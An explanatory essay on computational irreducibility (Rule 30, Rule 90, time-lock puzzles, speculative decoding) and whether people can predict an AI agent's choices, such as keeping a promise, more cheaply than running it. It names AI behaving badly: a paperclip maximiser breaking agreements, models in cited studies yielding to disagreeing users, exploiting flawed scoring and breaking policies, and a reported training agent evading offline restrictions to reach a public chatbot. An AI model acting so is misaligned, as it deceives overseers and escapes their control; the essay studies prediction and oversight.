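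A standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People who picture it as a mind may imagine persuading it that it would get more paperclips by trading with humans than by turning them into paperclips. *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* recommends instead picturing a device that checks how many paperclips each possible action would lead to and outputs the action that leads to the most. Such a device would keep an agreement with humans only if no other action led to more paperclips.

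Instrumental efficiency helps the reader answer that question in only one direction. If the reader can think of a way to break the agreement that would yield more paperclips than keeping it, they should expect the AI to break it, unless they have missed a flaw in the plan or an advantage of keeping the agreement. But if the reader can't think of such a way, the AI may still find one, because it can search more strategies than they can.

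## Computations that cannot be shortened

A reader who can't tell from the agent's goal whether it will keep the agreement may still be able to tell from its code. The reader could run the code, but that could take as much computation as the agent itself uses. A *shortcut* is a way to learn a computation's result with much less work than running it. For example, a program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total, 500,000,500,000, in three arithmetic operations.

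A computation is *computationally irreducible* if there is no shortcut to its later states. The idea comes from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, who has written about it since the early 1980s. He suspects that many systems are irreducible, including three bodies in orbit around one another. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, he writes that scientists have tended to assume that anyone clever enough, with the right model of a system, can predict it with far less computation than the system itself goes through. A formula makes this possible for two orbiting bodies, but nobody has found a comparable formula for three.

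### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each live or dead. At every step all the cells update at once, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be live or dead in eight ways, and a rule has to give a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered.

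Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both dead, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. Starting from one live cell, they produce these rows:

```
          Rule 90      Rule 30
step 0   ....#....    ....#....
step 1   ...#.#...    ...###...
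step 2   ..#...#..    ..##..#..
step 3   .#.#.#.#.    .##.####.
step 4   #.......#    ##..#...#
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut. If a live cell is 1 and a dead cell is 0, each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. So a cell is live exactly when an odd number of routes lead to it from the original cell, where a route moves one place left or right at each step. A route of n steps with k moves to the right ends at position 2k − n, counting from the centre. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), the number of ways to choose which k of the n steps go right. The live cells therefore match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle.

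We can tell whether these enormous numbers are odd without calculating them. By a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas, C(n, k) is odd exactly when, in binary, n has a 1 in every place where k has a 1. Nersissian (2026) uses this theorem in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*.

Take the cell 24 places to the right of the centre after 1,000 steps. Here n = 1,000 and k = 512, because 2 × 512 − 1,000 = 24. In binary,

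1,000 = 1111101000
512 = 1000000000,

so the cell is live. For the centre cell k is 500, or 0111110100, which has a 1 in the sixteens place where 1,000 has a 0, so the centre cell is dead. Running the automaton for 1,000 steps would have taken about a million cell updates, and the test compares ten pairs of digits. After a billion steps, it would be about 10¹⁸ updates against 30 pairs of digits.

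This method doesn't work for Rule 30 because the rule depends on whether the middle and right cells are both dead. Written as arithmetic, with p, q and r for the left, middle and right cells, the rule is p + q + r + qr, again keeping only whether the result is odd or even. The product qr comes from the "both dead" condition, and it means one can't simply count routes. Wolfram points out that without this product the rule would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory and a shortcut much like the one above.

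Parts of Rule 30's pattern are still easy to predict. Nersissian gives a formula for the cell seven places in from the right-hand edge, whose values repeat every 32 steps. That cell is live at step 5, so it is also live at step 1,000,005, because 1,000,000 is a multiple of 32. But the centre cell gets one place further from the edge at every step, and Nersissian proves that the repeating patterns get longer without limit further in. Finding their lengths is also hard. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, calculated 41 terms of a sequence that determines these lengths and saw no regularity that would give the nth term in less than exponential time. A cell deep inside the pattern may have a short formula, but Nersissian notes that this doesn't limit the work needed to find it.

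### The prize questions

On 1 October 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column, the successive states of the cell that was live at the start. Does the column ever settle into a repeating pattern? Are live and dead cells equally common in the long run? Does computing the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps?

The first question was still open in September 2026. The column doesn't become periodic in its first billion steps, and Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column of the pattern can ever become periodic. Condrey (2026) proves in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column can become permanently live or permanently dead if the automaton starts from a finite set of live cells. The proof doesn't rule out a column that eventually repeats with a period of two or more.

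The first billion cells of the column contain 500,025,038 live cells and 499,974,962 dead ones. These counts are nearly equal, but they don't establish what happens in the limit. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a short proof that each later cell is equally likely to be live or dead if a fair coin flip sets each starting cell. The proof doesn't apply when the automaton starts from one live cell, because then nothing is random.

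Only the third question is directly about shortcuts. Running the automaton takes about n² cell updates, and Wolfram expects that known regularities in the pattern could be used to reduce this somewhat. Nobody appears to have found a method that takes fewer than n steps, or to have proved that none exists. Such proofs are rare, and according to Wolfram, almost all the explicit lower bounds proved so far are weak, showing little more than that a program must at least read its input. Here the input is n, which has only about log₂ n binary digits, so this bound is far below n. Even if the answer to the third question is yes, there could still be a method that takes n steps instead of n².

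Wolfram expects no shortcut mostly because his attempts to find one have failed. He trained neural networks to predict the column, without success, and ran many statistical tests that found no departure from randomness. This is some evidence, but apparent randomness has misled people before. *Insights Gained after a Decade of Cellular Automata-based Cryptography* (2024) describes how cryptographers broke a random-number generator that Wolfram had built on Rule 30. Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach exploited the fact that one of the three cells enters the rule by simple addition. Their attack doesn't speed up prediction from a known starting row, but the structure it used was clearly visible in the rule.

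A computation can also stay irregular for a long time and then become simple. Langton's ant is an imaginary ant on a grid of white and black squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, describes how the ant wanders apparently at random for some 10,000 steps and then starts to repeat a pattern of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line. If the grid started all white, the squares ahead of the ant are still white, so the pattern must keep repeating, and anyone can work out where the ant will be a billion steps later. Nobody has proved that this happens from every starting grid with a finite number of black squares.

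### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that the usual explanation of irreducibility isn't robust. On that explanation, the only way to know a system's state after n steps is to go through all the earlier states. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 with every live cell stored as dead and every dead cell as live, then swaps them back in the last row. It produces none of the automaton's actual rows before the last, so by the usual explanation Rule 30 is not irreducible. But the program has done all the same work, so it isn't a shortcut in any useful sense.

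Another definition requires only that no program gets the answer faster. Zwirn and Delahaye think this loses part of the idea, because a program could skip the earlier states without saving any time. For example, until the 1990s people assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the digits before it. Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them in 1995, but, as Wolfram notes, it still takes at least on the order of n steps.

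They also consider measuring how complicated each state is, but reject this because some computations produce only a yes or a no, which is never complicated, however long it took to find. Asking about one particular n doesn't help either, because there is always a very fast program that just prints the right answer for that n. The definition has to be about programs that give the right answer for every n.

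Let f be a function that takes each natural number n to another natural number f(n). For a cellular automaton, f(n) could be row n written as a binary number. Zwirn and Delahaye's programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They define irreducibility in three steps:

1. An *enumerating machine* for f is a program that is given n and writes out f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), in that order. Let E(n) be the time the most efficient enumerating machine takes.
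2. An *approximation* of an enumerating machine writes out other results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, and there is a helper program that turns each rᵢ into f(i) quickly. "Quickly" means in much less than E(n)/n, the average time per value.
3. The function f is *computationally irreducible* if every program that computes f is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

The program that runs Rule 30 with live and dead cells swapped is no longer a counterexample. A helper can recover each original row by swapping the cells back, so the program counts as an approximation.

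The theorem is that if f is irreducible, no program computes it faster than the most efficient enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. If T(n) is the time some program takes to compute f(n), there is a constant c such that

E(n) ≤ c · T(n)

for all large enough n. To prove it, take any program that computes f. Because f is irreducible, the program writes out results r₁, …, rₙ along the way. Modify it so that whenever one of these results appears, it pauses, uses the helper to write out f(i), and then carries on. The modified program is an enumerating machine, so it can't be substantially faster than the best one. The n pauses together take much less than n × E(n)/n = E(n), so the original program can't be substantially faster either.

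Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the helper's time limit in the definition of an approximation after the mathematician Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample. The helper may now take up to about 1/n of the time that the fastest program of any kind needs to compute f(n). A much stricter limit wouldn't work for automata like Rule 30, because a row has up to 2n + 1 cells and the helper needs on the order of n steps just to write it out.

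Zwirn also distinguishes *strongly irreducible* functions, which require the long computation for every n, from merely irreducible ones, which require it for infinitely many n. Suppose f is strongly irreducible, and define g so that its odd-numbered values are the values of f, in order, and its even-numbered values are all 1. Then g is irreducible, but half of its values take no work to predict. A computation can therefore have no general shortcut and still be easy to predict much of the time.

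### Has anyone found an irreducible computation?

The theorem applies only once someone has shown that every possible program for f passes close to all the intermediate values. This is at least as hard as showing directly that no program is faster, and nobody has done it for any function. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that proving the existence of computationally irreducible functions was still an open mathematical problem. Rule 30 and Rule 110, another of the 256 automata, are only candidates.

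The 2011 list of candidates includes the function that gives 2ⁿ in decimal digits. An enumerating machine for this function has to write out 2, 4, 8 and so on, which takes on the order of n² digits for large n. But a program can instead start from 2 and square repeatedly, getting 4, 16, 256 and, after ten squarings, 2¹⁰²⁴, which skips more than a thousand powers. With fast multiplication the total time is only a little more than proportional to n, so by Zwirn and Delahaye's own theorem this candidate isn't irreducible. Zwirn made the same point about skipped values in 2013, using powers of 3.

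Some computations also have no fastest program. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that for some problems, every program is much slower than another program for the same problem. That second program is much slower than a third, and so on, so there is no best time to use for comparison. Zwirn therefore restricts the definition to functions that do have a fastest program, up to a constant factor. He considers this a mild restriction, because Blum's problems are artificial and most people in the field think that natural problems don't behave this way. Leonid Levin also proved that a best program exists for a wide class of problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

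Even without Blum's theorem, a program's running time can be a poor guide to how long predicting its output must take. A program may needlessly count to a trillion before it prints its answer, and a reader who notices this can skip the counting. Irreducibility is defined by comparing other methods with the most efficient enumeration, which may be much faster than the given code.

The constant factor in the theorem also matters in practice, because irreducibility limits how many steps a reader can save but not how fast the reader's computer performs them. Someone who runs an irreducible program on a machine ten times as fast as the original will see the result first.

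### Chaos

Irreducibility differs from chaos, though both make deterministic systems hard to predict. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different states later on. Weather forecasts go wrong after a couple of weeks largely because nobody can measure today's weather exactly, and a faster computer would not fix the measurements. Rule 30 does not have this problem, because its starting row is a single live cell and is known exactly. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) argues that simple automata in general are hard to predict because nobody knows whether shortcuts exist or how to find them systematically, not because of measurement errors.

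A system can also be very sensitive to its starting point and still have a shortcut. If one cell in Rule 90's starting row changes, the difference spreads by one cell in each direction at every step, just as the pattern from a single live cell does. Binary digits still give the state of any cell at any step. Sensitivity makes prediction harder only for people who are unsure of the starting row. A reader with an exact copy of an agent's code is sure of the code but may be unsure of the agent's future inputs.

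### The time hierarchy theorem

Nobody has proved that an irreducible function exists, but theorists proved long ago that some problems take a lot of computing time. The time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. For example, if n is the length of the input, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps.

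Zwirn and Delahaye use this to show that no single method can predict the output of every program much faster than running it. A *universal machine* is a program that can run any other program on any input. It can do this with only a logarithmic slowdown. If someone could speed up a universal machine by much more than a factor of log² n, they could also speed up every other program by running it on that machine, including programs for problems that the hierarchy theorem shows cannot be solved that quickly.

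This result is unconditional and rules out a universal code-reading tool that always saves a lot of time. A particular program may still have a shortcut, as Rule 90 does. The hierarchy theorem also differs from irreducibility. It compares running times as inputs get longer, whereas the question about Rule 30 concerns later and later states from one fixed start. It also constrains only the time a computation takes and doesn't require the computation to pass through any particular intermediate results.

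### What is known about Rule 110

The strongest results are for the automaton Rule 110. A dead cell comes to life if its right neighbour is live, and a live cell dies only if both its neighbours are live. Matthew Cook proved that, given a suitable starting row, these rules can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general method can therefore answer certain questions about what Rule 110 will eventually do. But as Wolfram says, such a result shows only that suitable starting rows exist. It does not establish anything about a particular starting row or how long a particular prediction takes.

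Predicting Rule 110 for a given number of steps from a given starting row is also *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P-complete problems are the hardest in this class to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. If a reasonable number of processors could predict Rule 110 in time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input's length, every problem in P could be solved that fast. Most researchers doubt that this is possible, so adding processors probably won't make the prediction nearly instant.

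This is still much weaker than irreducibility. The conclusion depends on the unproven conjecture that some problems in P can't be solved this quickly in parallel. It also allows large speedups on a single computer. Evaluating a logic circuit is P-complete too, yet it takes time roughly proportional to the circuit's size. Predicting Rule 110 might likewise be P-complete and need only n steps where direct simulation needs n². Finally, the result covers all starting rows together. The hard cases use carefully arranged rows, and the pattern from a single live cell could have a shortcut even if those cases don't.

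### A shortcut for one party only

A computation is irreducible if nobody can shorten it. In practice, one person may have a shortcut that another lacks. Cryptographers use this difference to make *time-lock puzzles*, which are meant to hide a message until the recipient has done a certain amount of computation.

A small puzzle of this kind asks for the result of squaring 2 ten times modulo 77, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 77 at each squaring. Someone who follows the instructions gets

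2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16,

so the answer is 16. Squaring ten times amounts to calculating 2¹⁰²⁴, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the repeated squaring used earlier for powers of 2 is already part of the instructions.

The person who set the puzzle made 77 by multiplying two primes, 7 and 11. A theorem by Leonhard Euler implies that the powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat after every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 multiplications. Only the remainder of the exponent after division by 60 matters, and

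1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4.

The answer is therefore 2⁴ = 16, without any of the ten squarings.

Anyone can factor 77 or notice that the results repeat every four squarings. But a real puzzle uses a number with hundreds of digits, and the cycle is far too long to find by chance. Suppose the number has 600 digits and the puzzle requires a trillion squarings. The setter needs about 40 squarings to reduce the exponent and roughly 2,000 more to finish. At a million squarings a second, everyone else needs more than eleven days. As far as anyone knows, they can't speed this up by sharing the work among many computers, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before.

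Nobody has proved that outsiders have no shortcut. The puzzle's security depends on the belief that factoring large numbers is hard and that there is no other way to skip the squarings. An outsider has the complete procedure and every number it uses, and lacks only the pair of primes needed for the shortcut, which the published number already determines.

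## Whether an intelligent agent's choices can be predicted more cheaply

The setter of a time-lock puzzle builds a computation that outsiders can't shorten. People who build AI agents aren't trying to do that, so an agent's choices may not be as hard to work out in advance. Wolfram's principle, as Zenil and colleagues state it, is that most non-trivial systems take roughly as many steps to simulate as they take to run. Yampolskiy drops the "most" and takes irreducibility to mean that nobody can predict a program's complex behaviour without running the program. But Rule 90 has a shortcut even though its pattern looks intricate, so concluding that a particular agent's choices have none requires a reason that applies to agents.

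### The efficiency argument

The best reason is that thinking costs an agent time and electricity, and it may miss chances to act while it thinks. The argument goes like this:

1. If there were a much cheaper way to reach the same choices, the agent would do better by using it.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will find such methods and switch to them.
3. After the switch, the cheaper method is simply how the agent makes its choices, so a reader who uses it does as much work as the agent.
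4. The computation that remains therefore has no shortcut.

An agent that kept adding up whole numbers one at a time would eventually notice the formula for their total. A reader who knew the formula could compute the total faster than the agent only until the agent noticed it.

Premise 2 assumes that finding the shortcut is worth the trouble. If the search costs F, each use of the shortcut saves s, and the agent makes the choice N times, the search pays only if

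N · s > F.

An agent that makes the same kind of choice a million times a day has good reason to look for a faster way to make it. But it will decide only once whether to keep a particular promise, and a long search for a faster way to decide would probably take more computation than it saved. Choices like this may well have shortcuts that the agent never looked for. Someone predicting the agent from its code would have to do that search themselves, but might be willing to, because knowing the answer early can be worth far more to them than a little saved computation is to the agent.

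Premise 1 is only about methods that reach the same choices. An agent won't adopt a method that is right 95% of the time if the other 5% of its choices would be disastrous, but a reader might still find that method useful for predicting the agent. The reader may also want to know only one fact about what the agent will do, while the agent has to work out all of it. So even if the agent is perfectly efficient, approximate or incomplete predictions could take less computation than the agent's own reasoning.

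One might think that a long deliberation, at least, must be unpredictable, since an agent that pays for its thinking has no reason to go on once it knows the answer. But it may be nearly sure and still want to check. Suppose another week of thought has a 1% chance of changing the agent's mind, and that a change would be worth $1 million to it. The week is then worth up to

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

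A reader who works out only the agent's first inclination will predict its choice correctly 99% of the time without doing any of the week's deliberation. The prediction will be wrong only when deliberating changed the agent's choice.

### Guessing a large model's next word

Trained agents may be far from efficient. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and a standard model does roughly as much arithmetic for an obvious word as for a difficult one. *Speculative decoding* speeds up a large model by taking advantage of the obvious words. A small model, the drafter, guesses the next few words. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, whereas writing the words itself would take one pass for each. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own word, and the drafter continues from there.

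In *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared six designs for drafters and combined the best features into a seventh. With the language model Qwen3-8B, the combined design averaged 4.74 words per pass across ten sets of tasks, counting the one word that Qwen3-8B itself adds in each pass, and made the model 3.26 times as fast. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and shorter drafts, it averaged 5.57 words per pass on the five sets where that model's next word was least uncertain and 4.05 on the other five. Several companies, including DeepSeek and NVIDIA, now supply drafters with their models. This supports the idea that known ways to save computation get used, though here developers find them rather than the agents.

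But speculative decoding doesn't reduce the total arithmetic needed to get the large model's output, because the large model still processes every word of the final text, plus the guesses it rejects. Decoding is faster because the hardware would otherwise spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. The drafters that Zhou and colleagues tested also take the large model's internal states as input, which exist only because the large model is running.

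Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, used ordinary small models as drafters, which is closer to the reader's situation. The large model, with 7 billion weights, wrote out long reasoning for 500 mathematics problems. The drafter had 1.5 billion weights and came from the same family. When the large model always wrote its most probable word, the drafter's guess matched it 91% to 94% of the time, excluding problems where the large model reached its length limit.

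The drafter agreed with the large model at least 93% of the time on numbers and mathematical symbols, but 74.7% of the time on words such as "wait", "however" and "check". With a drafter from another family, agreement on those words fell to 36.7%. They often appear where the large model starts checking its earlier steps and may change its approach. A drafter can therefore predict most of a calculation correctly and still miss the point where the large model abandons it. Meng didn't measure whether the wrong guesses would have changed the final answer. Some may not have, because a "wait" can come before a check that finds no error.

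In 46 of the 500 problems, the large model got stuck rechecking its work until it ran out of space, and all 46 final answers were wrong. The model was easiest to predict while it was stuck, when it accepted almost 99% of the drafter's guesses.

The drafter also has a great advantage over someone who predicts the text in advance, because the large model corrects each mistake before the drafter guesses again. Meng found that the guesses got no worse over the first 8,000 words, but this was with the corrections. If each guess is right 93% of the time and mistakes are independent, the probability of getting 100 words in a row right is

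0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007,

or about one in 1,400. As with chess moves, the true figure depends on how the mistakes cluster, but a reader without corrections may soon be following a line of reasoning that the large model never began.

Exact agreement is a harsh test when the large model itself chooses at random between several words. Let p(x) be the probability that the large model gives to word x, and q(x) the probability that the drafter gives it. Under the usual method, which *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes, the large model accepts a guess with probability

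Σ min(p(x), q(x)),

where the sum runs over all the words. Suppose the large model gives 51% to "so" and 49% to "wait", and the drafter gives 49% to "so" and 51% to "wait". Their favourite words differ, but the acceptance probability is 0.49 + 0.49 = 98%. The drafter has got the probabilities almost exactly right. In Meng's runs with random choice, acceptance on words like "wait" was 78.8% for the drafter from the same family and 44.4% for the other. Still, a reader who has the probabilities right in this example can't tell whether the model will carry on or stop to reconsider.

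The evidence is mixed on whether the large model's confidence shows which guesses a reader should distrust. *PARD-2* (2026) reports that this confidence correlates strongly with whether the large model accepts a guess, and Zhou and colleagues found that the model tends to be less sure where it rejects one. But Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, found only a weak connection in 99,768 guesses by an older pair of models. In that study the large model was least certain in casual chat, yet it accepted the most guesses there. The reader also can't see the large model's confidence without running it. *R2R* (2025) describes a system that avoids this problem by using only the small model's internal states. A small extra network uses them to flag the words where the small model is about to diverge from the large model's reasoning. The reader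 would still have to run the large model to predict those words, but only those.

### Matching a chess engine's moves

Chess players can make a similar comparison by counting how often their own move is an engine's first choice. Even a modest player will probably match the engine fairly often, because some moves are forced and the player may have memorized the engine's moves in a familiar opening. These matches are weak evidence that the player could foresee a move the engine found by searching deeply. The count can also be too low. When two moves are equally good, the engine's first choice may change if it searches a little longer, and a player who chose the other move has made no mistake.

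One miss can be enough to lose the game. Some of Leela's opponents in Jerusalem lost despite high accuracy scores. Unlike match rates, accuracy scores can give credit for a move almost as good as the engine's, but both are averages over a whole game and can hide the one move that decided it.

### Most cases, or only part of the answer

Zenil and colleagues looked for shortcuts by trying to predict the results of a whole class of very small Turing machines, those with three states and two symbols, before the machines finished running. They ran each machine on 21 inputs for up to 1,000 steps. Some machines hadn't finished on some inputs, so the researchers gave the results they had to a program that looks for formulas that fit number sequences, and used the formulas to fill in the gaps. Then they ran the machines for longer to check the predictions.

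After some improvements, the method failed on only 8 of the 1,684 selected machines, or 0.47%. These eight used the most time and memory, and one ran for 894,481,409 steps before finishing. The machines are so small that most of them do something simple, so this result is no reason to expect a 99.5% success rate with an AI agent. But it shows that a method can predict nearly every computation in a class and still fail on the ones that take the most work. The predictor also used only earlier results, not the machines' rules, so a method that used the rules might have done better on those eight.

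Another way to save work is to predict only a system's large-scale behavior. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced blocks of cells in a cellular automaton with single cells that followed a simpler rule. For some automata that appear to be irreducible, the simpler system correctly predicted the large-scale pattern. Zenil and colleagues doubt that the approach helps much with Rule 30.

How much work a reader can save this way depends on the question. Suppose an agent's code scores a billion plans and carries out the one with the highest score. A reader can predict that the chosen plan will score at least 90 by finding one plan that does. Predicting that the chosen plan will keep an agreement requires showing that no plan that breaks the agreement scores highest. Even though the answer is only yes or no, a reader who can't rule out many plans at once may have to score as many as the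 agent does.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give an example in which one coarse fact about a model helps predict many of its answers. They asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 patients, who might or might not have chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked how likely the disease was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. From a model's answers to one group of questions, the researchers inferred a single number, its degree of belief that the patient was ill, and used it to predict the answers to the other group. They did the same with moves in a party game and forecasts of social-science experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

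Less capable models were harder to predict. This is compatible with Vinge's Principle because the researchers took the model's judgement of the patients from its own answers, so they didn't have to judge the patients as well as it did. But this method requires running the model on each case first. If forming the judgement takes most of the computation, predicting the decision afterwards saves little.

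### Language models that predict each other

A more direct test is to ask one model what another will do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict their own behaviour in imaginary situations, such as whether they would prefer a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained other models on records of the first models' behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on those records, predicted Llama 70B's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence that a model has access to facts about itself that an outsider can't get from its behaviour.

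Even if they are right, predicting its own answer may have taken the model about as much computation as answering. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the result is consistent with the model simulating its own run through the network. A real shortcut would let a model predict, in one run, something that takes it many runs to write. When Binder and colleagues tried questions about longer outputs, the models did no better than a simple baseline. Self-prediction also had no advantage on whether a model would tell users what they wanted to hear, with both predictors right in about three quarters of cases.

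Later work has questioned whether models know anything special about themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that a model may predict itself better than a very different model can simply because the two were trained differently, so it compares self-prediction with prediction by a nearly identical model. Models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but doesn't take this as proof that they are aware of their own processing.

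Models predict each other better when they are similar. Meng's drafter from the same family was twice as good at guessing words like "wait" as the one from another family. A small relative of the agent might therefore predict it fairly well with little compute, at least in the things the two have in common.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model has special access to its own states only if its reports are more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues found a case where the outsider does at least as well. They trained very simple classifiers to predict, in three categories, how strongly a model would lean towards its own knowledge when a prompt contradicted it, using only two names from the prompt or the correct answer. For Llama-3-70B, the classifier was right 50% of the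 time about when the model leaned on its own knowledge, and the model itself was right 46% of the time.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons, with twelve models and nine sets of behavioural tests. They measured, for instance, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, separately for each exam subject. They then correlated predictions with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. When models had only a description of the test, their predictions about themselves scored 0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but models did just as well, at 0.28, when asked the same about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves.

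The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models, which scored 0.53 without using the model being predicted. It did very well at predicting which subjects a model would find hard (0.83) and when a model would exploit flaws in a task's scoring (0.89). On one test of whether agents break the policies they work under, it scored −0.09, which is no better than guessing. Models differ most from one another on tests of this sort, so the average of the others predicts any one of them poorly.

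The people in the bargain could also ask the AI whether it will keep its promise. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models' estimates of their own rates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

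The predictors in these comparisons worked from questions and examples of behaviour, without analysing the other model's weights. A predictor that analysed them might do better, but the experiments don't show how much better or how much computation it would need.

### Rare choices with high stakes

A good average score is compatible with complete failure on the choices that matter most. Let r be the share of an agent's choices that are rare and important, a the predictor's accuracy on ordinary choices, and b its accuracy on the important ones. Its overall accuracy is

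(1 − r) · a + r · b.

If one choice in a thousand is important, a predictor that gets 95% of the ordinary choices right has an overall accuracy of about 95.0% when it gets all the important ones right and 94.9% when it gets them all wrong. That difference is too small to detect from a typical overall score.

Measuring b separately is difficult because a model's behaviour may hardly vary. Several of the most advanced models that Blandfort and Pawar studied behaved almost identically across all conditions of the tests where they acted as agents. The researchers had to leave those results out because a correlation needs variation. Someone who always forecast good behaviour from a model that almost never misbehaves would nearly always be right, but would miss every case of misbehaviour.

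There is good evidence that a small model can guess most of a larger model's words when it sees the text so far, and that some general tendencies can be predicted with little computation. But the systems tested differ far less in ability than people and a superintelligence would, and researchers could observe their choices many times. The AI in the bargain will decide only once whether to keep its promise, after it has become much more capable. If that decision follows from some short and stable part of its code, the people may be able to predict it with little computation. If it depends on what a long search turns up, these experiments give them no reason to expect an answer with much less computation than the search itself takes.

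## Running a copy of the agent instead of reading it

A reader who can't find a shortcut for predicting the agent can still run its code and see what it does. The commenter on Arbital who suggested working through Deep Blue's program on paper argued that people can do whatever a computer can, only much more slowly, so Vinge's Principle applies only when there is a time limit.

This is right in principle, but a person working by hand at one operation a second would need about 32,000 years to do a trillion operations. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each word it writes, so a model with 7 billion weights performs a trillion operations to write only about 70 words. Each word would take the person more than 400 years.

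So the reader needs computers, and how many depends on the agent. If the agent's hardware performs R operations a second and the reader's performs r, a deliberation that takes the agent time t will take the reader

t × R / r.

A reader with a thousandth of the agent's hardware needs nearly six weeks to reproduce an hour of the agent's thinking. That is fast enough if the decision is a year away, but too slow if the agent will act this afternoon.

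The people in the bargain control the computers that the young AI runs on, so they could run a copy of it at full speed. But the AI would have to keep its promise after it had grown into a superintelligence, possibly on far more hardware than anyone had when it made the offer. To see how that system would choose, they would have to build the hardware and let a copy grow on it, which would create the superintelligence they were trying to decide whether to allow.

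### What the copy lacks

A run needs an input as well as code, and the input that matters may not exist yet. The philosopher Jenann Ismael examines a fundamental form of this problem in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019). In a work published in 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of physics and the position and momentum of every particle, and could therefore predict everything that would ever happen. Ismael argues that nothing inside the universe could have this knowledge, even if the laws leave nothing to chance.

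In Newton's physics, a list of past events settles the future only if nothing is missing from it. However long the list is, something not on it, such as a rock approaching from far away, could change what happens next, and nobody inside the universe can rule this out by adding more events. In relativity, what happens here in an hour can depend on distant events whose light hasn't reached us yet, and we can't find out about them in advance because nothing travels faster than light.

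Most of the unknown inputs of an agent on Earth are ordinary, such as the next message someone sends it or tomorrow's news. A reader can guess many of these well, even though Ismael's argument rules out certainty about them.

Recorded inputs can make the simulation realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's most advanced models, has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. But a recording can't respond to the copy, so if the copy asks a question that the original model never asked, someone has to make up an answer.

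Connecting the copy to the real world would solve this, but its actions would then have real effects. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Running an agent always carries some risk that reading its code does not.

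The copy also lacks whatever the agent will learn later. Learning depends on experience, so a copy with different experiences may become a different agent. A developer may also retrain the agent with a procedure and data that aren't part of its code. Even a perfect run of the copy would then show only how the agent behaved before retraining.

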